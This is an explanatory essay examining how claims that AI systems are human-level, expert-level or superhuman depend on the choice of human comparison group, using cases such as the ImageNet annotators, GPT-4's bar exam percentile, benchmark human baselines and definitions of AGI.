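# Which people should AI be compared with when it is called human-level?

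## What is compared when an AI system is called human-level?

An AI system counts as human-level at a task when it scores about as well as people do, as expert-level when it matches people trained in the subject, and as superhuman, in the strict sense, when it beats the best people. To apply any of these labels, someone gives the system and some people the same task and compares their scores. Developers publish such comparisons when they release a model, and the labels then spread to news stories and policy debates.

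In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) consider comparing AI with people critical for working out when AI can automate a task. They also consider it useful for informing policymakers and the public about risk, because most of us have some intuition about what people can and cannot do. But "human" covers a very wide range of ability. They point out that whether an AI system counts as human-level depends on the benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) and on which people took it. AI researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers.

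### The parts of a claim

To check a claim that an AI system is human-level, a reader needs to know the task, the reference group, the baseline sample, the statistic and the conditions. The task is what the system and the people did, and it is usually narrower than the ability in the headline. The reference group is the population the claim is about, such as all adults or practising physicians. The baseline sample is the few people researchers test to represent that population, because they cannot test everyone in it.

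The sample can differ from the group it represents in ways that a casual reader will miss. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents with a bearing on biosecurity, compares models with a "human expert" score. The people who produced the score had a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience, and all had at least two years of Python programming experience. The Python requirement presumably suits the tasks, but it excluded the many good biologists who cannot program. The score therefore represents biologists who code, although most readers will take "human expert" to mean biologists in general.

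Some human baselines are assumed without testing any people. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI results with "human baselines" on several benchmarks. For medical diagnosis the humans are generalist physicians working without search, and for graduate-level science they are domain experts. For office tasks and household chores the human score is assumed to be 100%, because the designers chose tasks that people routinely do. A note under the chart correctly states that scores are not comparable across rows, but the chart still uses the same label for measured and assumed scores.

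Researchers compute the human baseline from the sample, and they have to choose which statistic to use. ABC-Bench uses the mean. A median, the score of the middle person, would be less sensitive to one or two people who did very badly. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how good AI systems are at experimental research, uses the best human attempt on each task, with at least two experts attempting each one. A model can therefore fall short of the TasteVal baseline and still beat the typical expert who took the test. The best attempt also tends to rise as researchers hire more people, while the mean does not. Researchers can also use a group answer, which several people reach by vote, average or discussion.

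The comparison also depends on how long people had, what tools they could use and what they earned. ABC-Bench allowed five hours per task, paid $200 for each one finished and banned AI help, which its researchers checked for with screenshots. TasteVal gave its experts the same computing budget, time limit and AI coder as the systems under test, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific and paid £15 an hour. They could search the internet and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively. The resulting "human" score may therefore include some AI assistance, which matters a good deal if it is later compared with a model's score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions,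 response format and tools.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned this list into a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the statistic used and its uncertainty, the time allowed, the resources available and, preferably, how the study motivated people to try hard. If participants are bored or badly paid, the human baseline comes out too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is. They also point to developers' reports that place a model "above human average" without saying who the humans were.

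### Five groups and three kinds of claim

Most claims use one of five groups:

- The average adult is the middle of the score distribution of adults in a stated country or in the world.
- Crowdworkers are people who earn a fee per task through an online platform, usually without special knowledge of the subject.
- Students are people still in education, whom university researchers can recruit easily and whose exams often double as AI benchmarks.
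- Domain experts have training or practice in the field of the test (a chemist answering physics questions is a skilled non-expert instead).
- Top performers are the few best people at a task, such as champions or medallists.

The right comparison group depends on what the claim is for. If the claim is that a system can do a job, it should be compared with the people now paid to do that job. If the claim is that it can do research as well as researchers can, they are the comparison group. TasteVal makes this second kind of comparison, and its 24 human participants all had research experience directly related to their tasks.

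A single expert baseline can't settle all claims about risk, because some concern a skilled person whose work a system might replace and others concern an unskilled person whom it might help. For the unskilled person, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it. As McCaslin and colleagues noted in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both regarded a system as high-risk if it could either automate the work of a junior AI researcher or give uplift to a malicious novice trying to develop biological or chemical weapons.

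### The ImageNet annotators

An early and often repeated "better than human" result shows how limited the human comparison behind such a claim can be. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 an annual contest used part of it to compare image-recognition programs. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when the winner was GoogLeNet, a neural network from Google.

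Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, wanted a human figure to compare with that. They built a web page that showed one photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, often because they did not know that the right category existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators, A1 and A2, who practised first.

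| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet made a third more errors than A1 and half as many as A2. Neither annotator represents an obvious reference group. Both had studied for the test, so they were not average adults, but they were not experts on its subject matter either. Fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 dog breeds in the set, accounted for 37% of A1's errors, and Russakovsky and colleagues expected that specialists could make significantly fewer errors of this kind. They also roughly estimated how well the two annotators could do together, by counting an image as correct if either of them was right. By that measure, the pair got all but five of the 204 images they both labelled right, an error rate of 2.4%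 against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This estimate favours the humans, because it assumes that somebody always knows which annotator to believe.

In February 2015, two papers compared their systems with the human error rate of 5.1% estimated by Russakovsky and colleagues. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94% for a Microsoft system and called it the first to surpass human-level performance on the ImageNet challenge. *Batch Normalization* (2015), a Google paper, reported 4.82% and described this as better than the estimated accuracy of human raters. The Microsoft paper explained that the human figure came from one well-trained annotator and 1,500 images, and added that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (Eckel,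 2015), repeated the second caveat but omitted the first. It said the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" at the task and gave 5.1% as the error rate "humans" had achieved.

The Microsoft system's lead of 0.16 percentage points was also too small to establish that it beat even this one person. A1's error rate was measured on only 1,500 images, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to about 6%.

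Even so, the figure became a standard reference. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) took its estimate of human-level performance from the ImageNet team's paper, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human". Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the ImageNet paper who competed against a network on the task, says on his website that people jokingly call him the reference human for ImageNet.

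Programs' error rates fell clearly below the human figure of 5.1%, reaching 2.25% by 2017. Comparisons with better samples of people show a smaller gap. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) compared models with the best labeller from a later human study, using corrected labels, and found that a leading model was 97.8% accurate and the person 97.4%. On everyday objects, excluding animals and other organisms, the person was still more accurate, at 99.0% against 98.1%.

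### Which humans, which tasks, what conditions?

Newer tests ask a question about each image instead of asking for one of 1,000 categories, but the result still depends on how researchers test the people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 models 960 such questions, each reduced to a choice between two answers. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only 6 models beat them, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even 81.0% is not the most people could score, because the participants could not zoom in on small details.

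Most published work doesn't report enough for readers to make this kind of check. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without reporting how many people were tested, and only one stated a time limit.

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Those choices largely determine whether a system meets the description. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert and the whole human population set different thresholds, so nobody can score the claim until someone picks one. The choice of tasks also affects the result, because a person who selects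 them after the system exists can select the ones it happens to do well.

Naming the group is not always enough, either. Aguilera Briones takes a stylised claim, that current systems have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and reads it in two ways. If outperforming means winning on a chosen list of tasks, the claim can pass. If the system has to match that adult across the full range of mental abilities, it failed on the 2024–2025 evidence in the paper, largely because the systems of the time were very weak at long-term memory. (Rival definitions of general intelligence add further disagreements of their own.)

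One objection to the demanding reading is that it sets the wrong standard, and that a system should count as human-level if it does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, whatever its memory is like. Aguilera Briones accepts that this has force, but regards it as an argument for preferring one standard over another, which its proponents should make openly instead of leaving it implicit in the word "human". That seems right, and it doesn't depend on the paper's scoring of rival definitions, which so far reflects only one rater's judgement.

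The choice of people decides whether a system counts as human-level when its score lies between the scores of the groups a reader might have in mind, as GoogLeNet's did between A1's and A2's. If a system instead beat the top performers on tasks that somebody else had fixed in advance, and the people had ample time and good tools, switching to a weaker group would not normally change the verdict.

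## How far can the choice of people change the verdict?

GPT-4's score on the American bar exam is the best-documented case of a result whose ranking depends on the people it is compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The same score falls anywhere from about the 90th percentile to about the 45th, depending on which test-takers one counts.

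### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Law graduates take the bar exam to become lawyers. Many US states use a common version, the Uniform Bar Exam, which gives half of its 400 points to 200 multiple-choice questions and half to essays and other legal writing. GPT-4 scored 298, and most of those states pass anyone who reaches 270. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for it, so the top-10% figure must have come from another source.

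In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the reported percentile. OpenAI's technical report gave none, and the only clue was a footnote in an early draft by the researchers who had run the test, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart was for the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

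February is an odd month to choose, because the main sitting is in July and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Repeaters score much lower than first-timers, and the median February candidate in Illinois scored about 264 on the Uniform Bar Exam, compared with 282 in July. Martínez therefore also compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups, and the table gives its approximate percentile in each.

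| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 scored higher than nine in ten February candidates, but more than half of the people who qualified as lawyers scored higher than GPT-4. (The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, while the body puts it at the 45th. The abstract probably used a rounded score, since the paper's conversion table gives 48 for a score of 300.) Even the people in the weakest group here have typically spent seven years in higher education, and GPT-4 would rank even higher among all the world's adults.

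The choice of comparison group also changes how large the improvement over the previous model looks. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th percentile, which implies a gain of about 80 percentile points. Martínez estimates a gain of 60 points among first-timers, from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd, and 45 points among those who passed.

### Reproducing the calculation

The Illinois figures come from the state's charts. The other two rows are calculated, because nobody publishes the scores of first-timers or of successful candidates separately. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is defined by its mean and standard deviation. The NCBE gives a first-timer mean of 143.8 for the multiple-choice half. It scales the essay half to match, so the mean for the whole exam is about 287.6.

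Martínez inferred the standard deviation from New York's pass mark of 266 and its published failure rate for first-time takers. On a bell curve, the share of people below a score determines how many standard deviations that score is from the mean. If 27% failed, for instance, the pass mark would be 0.61 standard deviations below the mean. The pass mark is 21.6 points below the mean, so the standard deviation would be 21.6 divided by 0.61, or about 35. A standard deviation of 35 also reproduces nearly all of the percentiles in Martínez's tables.

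If first-timers' scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4's score of 298 beats 62% of all first-timers but only 45% of those who pass. The score is 10.4 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, above the mean, which places it above 62 of every 100 first-timers. The usual pass mark of 270 is 0.50 standard deviations below the mean, so 31 of the 100 fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 therefore outscores all 31 who fail and 31 of the 69 who pass.

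The same steps work for any group selected by a cut-off on the test itself. If P is the share of the whole group that scores below the model, and C is the share below the cut-off, then for a model above the cut-off:

percentile within the selected group = (P − C) / (1 − C)

The cut shrinks the group but keeps everyone who beat the model, so the model's percentile falls. The drop equals the percentage of people who beat the model before the cut, multiplied by C / (1 − C), where C is the share of people removed. Here C / (1 − C) is 0.45. Before the cut, 38% of first-timers beat GPT-4, so its percentile drops by 17 points. A model at the 93rd percentile of first-timers would drop only 3 points, because only 7% of them beat it.

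GPT-4's percentile in a mixed group is the average of its percentiles in each part, weighted by size. This gives a rough check on the July figure. About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters, and they score 16 points below first-timers on the multiple-choice half. If they are equally far behind on the essays, their mean is about 256, and GPT-4 outscored 89% of them. It outscored 62% of first-timers, so the weighted average is 68%, which matches the Illinois chart. The same method puts GPT-4 at only the 78th percentile in a February group with 60% repeaters, so repeaters alone don't explain the 90th percentile figure. February's first-timers are presumably also weaker than July's.

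The essay figure of 15 is less certain than the others. Martínez got it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, half of the pass mark, as if they had all failed. But candidates pass on their total score, so some lawyers passed with less than 135 on the essays because they did well on the multiple-choice questions. Martínez concedes that the assumption is implausible and expects the errors in the two halves to cancel. The true figure for the essays is probably a few points above the 15th percentile. More generally, when people are chosen by something other than the test score, such as a degree or a job title, the model's percentile drops less if that criterion is only loosely related to the score.

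### What else moved the percentile

Prompting affected GPT-4's percentile about as much as the choice of comparison group did. In Martínez's tests, the model got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when given only the question and a bare request to answer it. With worked examples and a detailed prompt, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed the exam, those scores rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half. That 34-point gap is wider than the 26-point gap between GPT-4's percentile among February candidates (95th) and among people who passed (69th) on the same questions.

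The essay score is uncertain for a different reason, which is that official graders did not mark the essays. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* that two of them, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on the marks together, using sample good answers released by state bars. Peers who saw selected answers gave marks as high or higher. Official graders have a detailed marking guide, train for the job and first practise on 30 essays so that their marks agree. Martínez calculated that an essay score 9 points lower would have put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-timers on the essays, and below the 5th among lawyers.

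The scores of people who pass the bar exam may understate what they could do. A higher score doesn't earn a better licence, so candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) describes a talk in which Martínez compared candidates to recruits who need to run a seven-minute mile and don't train to run a faster one.

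### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. In May 2023 they told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, whose education had not suffered from it. Neither point answers the objection that February candidates are mostly people who have failed before.

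The main text of their final paper drops the 90th percentile and compares the score, now 297, with the pass marks, which range from 260 to 273 depending on the state. It also compares GPT-4's 75.7% on the multiple-choice half with the human average of 68.0%. GPT-4 passed in every state that uses the exam, and this claim is much easier to defend because it doesn't depend on who else took the exam. Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to overturn the pass.

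Martínez favours comparing GPT-4 with first-time test-takers, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to show how it compares with an actual lawyer. That seems correct, although most people who have just passed the bar have yet to practise.

### Bar exams in 2026

The argument over February and July now mostly doesn't matter for multiple-choice law questions. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (March 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 multiple-choice questions of the type used in the bar exam. Each model missed between 13 and 23, so the lowest score was 88.5%. Descrybe sells a competing legal system, so it had no reason to flatter them. GPT-4's best result, 79.5%, was already at the 87th percentile of first-time takers and the 82nd of those who passed, so these models were above both if the questions were similarly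 difficult. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

The people who take the bar exam also change from year to year. NCBE (2026) reports that the average multiple-choice score fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. If scores fell by that much on both halves of the exam, a model's score of 298 would rank about four percentile points higher. Ten jurisdictions have also moved to a redesigned exam, so future models will answer different questions and be compared with different people.

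On exams that depend on writing, the choice of comparison group still decided the verdict in 2026. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared eight models with 42 students on essays from the Thai bar exam, mixing the models' answers in with the students'. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got 20 points out of 30, far above the median student's 11.5 but below the best student's 21. The conventional pass mark is 15, so both models would have passed and the median student would have failed. Five of the eight models did no better than the median student.

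In Taiwan, AI can be compared with candidates for different legal careers. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that five models reached the standard for admission as a lawyer, which requires placing in the top third of candidates, but none reached the standard for judges and prosecutors. Other AI models marked the answers, so the exact scores deserve some caution. The strongest OpenAI model among the five, GPT-5.2, is also no longer current.

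When a law school grades on a curve, each mark depends on how the rest of the class did. Professors at the University of Maryland graded OpenAI's o3 alongside their own students in 2025 and gave it marks from A+ to B, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). They repeated the exercise a year later with GPT-5.5, which did not do noticeably better, as ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports. An A+ there means better than nearly everyone in one class at one school, and the same answers could earn a different grade somewhere else.

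### One scale for models and people

The bar exam compares a model with several groups on one test. A more ambitious project tries to do it across dozens of tests at once, by placing groups of people on a scale originally built for ranking models. The scale comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and linked the two with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S:

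expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50% on it. The number α sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

The resulting capability numbers, such as 2.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no obvious meaning. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried to give them meaning. It collected human scores that other researchers had published, sorted the people into tiers, and entered each tier as though it were another model.

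| Tier | Evidence behind it | Capability | Models pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowdworkers on two benchmarks | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Four scores, one from a single doctoral student | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Two scores on one benchmark and an estimate | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | One team score and one rate of agreement | 2.97 | No date given |
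| Top performer | Two individuals | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The "average humans" here are crowdworkers, not average adults, and the "skilled generalists" are mostly skilled non-experts. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the lab's data when it published the scale. It scored 2.81, above the single expert and just below the committee.

The dates come from a straight line through the capability scores of the best three models at each point in time. The line rises by roughly 0.8 points a year, so if a tier is one point too high or too low, its date is wrong by more than a year.

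### How well does the scale hold up?

Most of the tiers are based on very little data. The top performers are one player of GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took a test called MATH. Both scored 90%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered the medallist's score under the hardest level of MATH, but according to its own table the score covers problems of all levels, so the entry presumably overstates human performance at the hardest level.

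High scores also make capability hard to estimate precisely. In the formula, raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.2/α to the estimated capability, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.75/α, almost four times as much. If α were 1 on both tests, raising both scores from 90% to 95% would push the forecast back by about 11 months. The lab gives a 95% range of May 2027 to March 2028 for that forecast and acknowledges that this range excludes uncertainty about where the top performers belong.

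The lower tiers also have problems. Crowdworkers got 88.4% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 34.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and their position is a compromise between the two. The benchmark's creators estimated the experts' MMLU score without testing any experts. One of the committee's two figures is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, rather than the share of questions they would get right.

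A more serious problem is that the average human ranks above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert when the lab includes every benchmark it has. The scale measures a test's difficulty by how much models struggle with it. Ordinary people have mostly taken tests of common sense, which they find easy but older models found hard. Experts have mostly taken difficult science tests, and almost nobody has given them the easy ones. So crowdworkers get credit for answering questions that the scale rates as difficult, even though any expert could answer them too. When the lab filled some of the gaps by assuming that experts would score 100% on tests where ordinary people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human.

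For its main results, the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including the common-sense ones. This is reasonable if the scale is only about technical and scientific questions, as the lab says it is. But the clean ordering from average human to top performer then depends partly on which tests the lab kept.

One reader objected that the crossing dates can't be right in any ordinary sense, since average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that matching experts on a benchmark does not mean replacing them at work, but that real experts did take these tests and scored lower than the models. The lab has the stronger argument about the test results. But a label like "domain expert" still makes it easy to think a model matches experts in general, when the score only shows how a few experts did on a few tests.

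By late August 2026 the lab had largely accepted that one scale was not enough. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives every model and every human tier four abilities instead of one, and each benchmark draws on them in different proportions. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, which is too few to determine the abilities, so the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The data can therefore no longer show that this ordering is wrong.

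The verdict now depends on the ability:

- On scientific knowledge, models have probably passed every human tier, including top performers.
- On long computer tasks, the best models were just reaching the skilled generalist.
- On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average human but not the experts, whom the trend would reach in spring 2027.

In four of the ten runs of the analysis, models were still below even the average human on puzzles. The dates also changed a lot between versions. In the first, models passed domain experts in May 2025, but in the second, every model since 2023 is above all the human tiers on scientific knowledge. The lab attributes this to the benchmarks, which measure recall across a whole field more than the ability to do science.

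### The 2027 forecast against 2026 results

When the lab published its first scale, it named FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as one of two benchmarks showing that AI had not yet reached elite human performance. The only human score for it in the lab's data is 35%, the share of problems that about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists solved between them in four and a half hours. The hardest part, Tier 4, has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

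GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro then set a record of 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra that autumn. Part of the rise comes from a revision of the benchmark between the GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5 results, which corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and generally raised scores, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Corrections can't explain most of the rise from 31% to 97.6%, though, because scores on the same revised problems still rose from about 75% for GPT-5.5 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

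No champion mathematician has a published score on Tier 4, so the margin by which GPT-6 Astra beats one is unknown. But a person who needs weeks to solve a single problem in their own field would not solve nearly all the Tier 4 problems, which span many fields. For mathematics, the forecast date of October 2027 was about a year too late.

The puzzle forecast from August also looks too slow. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, up from its predecessor's 7.8%. It also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But on two tests of long, practical computer work, Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same model scored 59.3% and 57.9%. A single date for passing "top performers" hides this difference between puzzles and long tasks.

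### When the choice makes no difference

If a model outscores everyone who took a test, comparing it with a different group of them cannot change the verdict. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking scored 50 points more on the University of Tokyo's 2026 entrance exams than the best applicant to the university's medical track, its most competitive, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. Cram school teachers marked the essays. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found something similar in India, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the average of past top scorers on all four multiple-choice law exams it took.

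The choice of people also doesn't change the verdict when a system scores very low. GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile of first-time bar candidates and at the very bottom when compared with those who passed, so it didn't matter whether the comparison used candidates from the February exam.

The choice of people also stops mattering when the groups score alike, as they often do on tasks that nearly everyone can manage. On ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles, a panel of ordinary people and a panel of science and engineering graduates both scored 98%, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's 98.5%. Crowdworkers alone averaged 77%, so pooling people's answers raised scores considerably, but education made no difference between the panels.

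## Who is the average adult?

Some claims about human-level AI concern general ability rather than performance on one test. They usually refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do most of the mental work people can. Definitions of AGI compare it with groups ranging from anyone who finished secondary school to the top tenth of every profession, and few use the average adult.

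### The people in the definitions

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) defines levels of AGI that later papers still cite. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are people who have the skill a task needs, so the comparison for writing in English includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

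This restriction matters most for skills that few people learn. Most of the world's adults can't read Portuguese, so the median adult would score close to zero on a Portuguese reading test. A system that knew a few hundred words would beat the median adult but score below everyone who can read the language. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the Competent level for its definition of AGI but describes it as "median human-level", which leaves out the skill requirement. Under a literal reading, a system could count as an AGI even if it were worse at most specialised tasks than nearly everyone who does them.

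*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult". It divides mental ability into ten areas, based on a theory that psychologists built from over a century of test results, and makes each area worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, though stronger models have since replaced both. Neither earned any points for storing new long-term memories. The score is the share of the listed abilities that a system has, not the percentage of well-educated adults it outperforms.

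A typical well-educated adult probably couldn't get a perfect score. The knowledge questions cover anything important enough that most such people have been exposed to it, including much they have forgotten. One sample question is about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and another is about the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and most graduates would presumably miss at least one of them.

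Google DeepMind proposed a more specific group in 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). The researchers wanted to sample people widely and to learn how well systems would cope in real situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop through schooling.

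Other definitions compare AI with people who are good at the work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether a system is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 hard assignments and judged it "almost" an AGI. But the comparison group varied. Mollick compared a short film that the model made with code to a human expert's work, but compared its business plan to what a team of MBA students might produce by the end of a semester. The plan could be very good by that standard and still be worse than an experienced founder's.

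Surveys of AI researchers have compared machines with human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". People who do a task for a living are mostly good at it, so a machine would have to beat surgeons at surgery and translators at translation. The definition leaves open whether it must beat the typical surgeon or the best one. The combined forecast of 1,714 respondents in 2023 was a 50% chance that machines would reach this level by 2047.

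The wording of the task can change a forecast even when the people stay the same. The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance until 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, find this gap surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and they don't know what explains it.

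The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which an AGI had to outperform the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, and 2050 as the likely year if so. A footnote to the same post describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a harder target than the one in the survey question, because one professional in ten is better than the 90th percentile.

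| Definition | People | Standard | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Competent level | Adults with the relevant skill | Median | Most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Match or exceed | Ten areas of ability |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Adults with upper secondary education | A percentile for each faculty | Ten faculties |
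| Mollick | Experts | As good as most | Most intellectual tasks on a computer |
| Grace and colleagues | Workers | Better and cheaper | Every task |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professionals | 90th percentile | 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation |

### Adults who did not finish school

DeepMind's education rule excludes every adult who did not complete upper secondary education. These adults are a small minority in the United States but the majority in many poorer countries, where they include a large share of older people, who grew up when fewer schools existed. The rule doesn't specify which country the sample should represent, which matters because people who finish school are a more select group in places where few do.

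A system at the median of the educated sample therefore ranks higher among all adults. The calculation is the one for the bar exam in reverse, because it adds people back instead of removing them. Suppose the rule excludes a share S of the world's adults, and all of them would score below the sample's median. A system at that median beats everyone the rule excludes and half of everyone else:

percentile among all adults = S + (1 − S) / 2

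If the rule excluded 20% of adults, the system would be at the 60th percentile of all adults. If it excluded half, the system would be at the 75th. These are upper limits, because some people who left school early would score above the median. If schooling made no difference to a task, the system would stay at the 50th percentile however many people the rule excluded. The system's percentile is presumably close to the upper limit for vocabulary and written mathematics, and close to the 50th for recognising faces.

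Still, there is a good case for the rule. Many tests assume that people can read long instructions and are used to answering exam questions. People who never had the chance to learn these skills may fail for reasons that have little to do with reasoning or memory, and including them would lower the human baseline and make the AI look better by comparison. But if they are excluded, the result describes only people who finished school, and a headline calling it "human-level" would leave out what may be billions of people.

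### The median on ten faculties at once

Very few people score at or above the median on everything, so a system that does is unusual by human standards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides the mind into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, it gives the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. It describes a system above the median on all ten as matching the capabilities of at least half the sample.

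Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but it is not the same half for every faculty. If a person's scores on ten faculties were unrelated to each other, the chance of being above the median on all ten would be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024.

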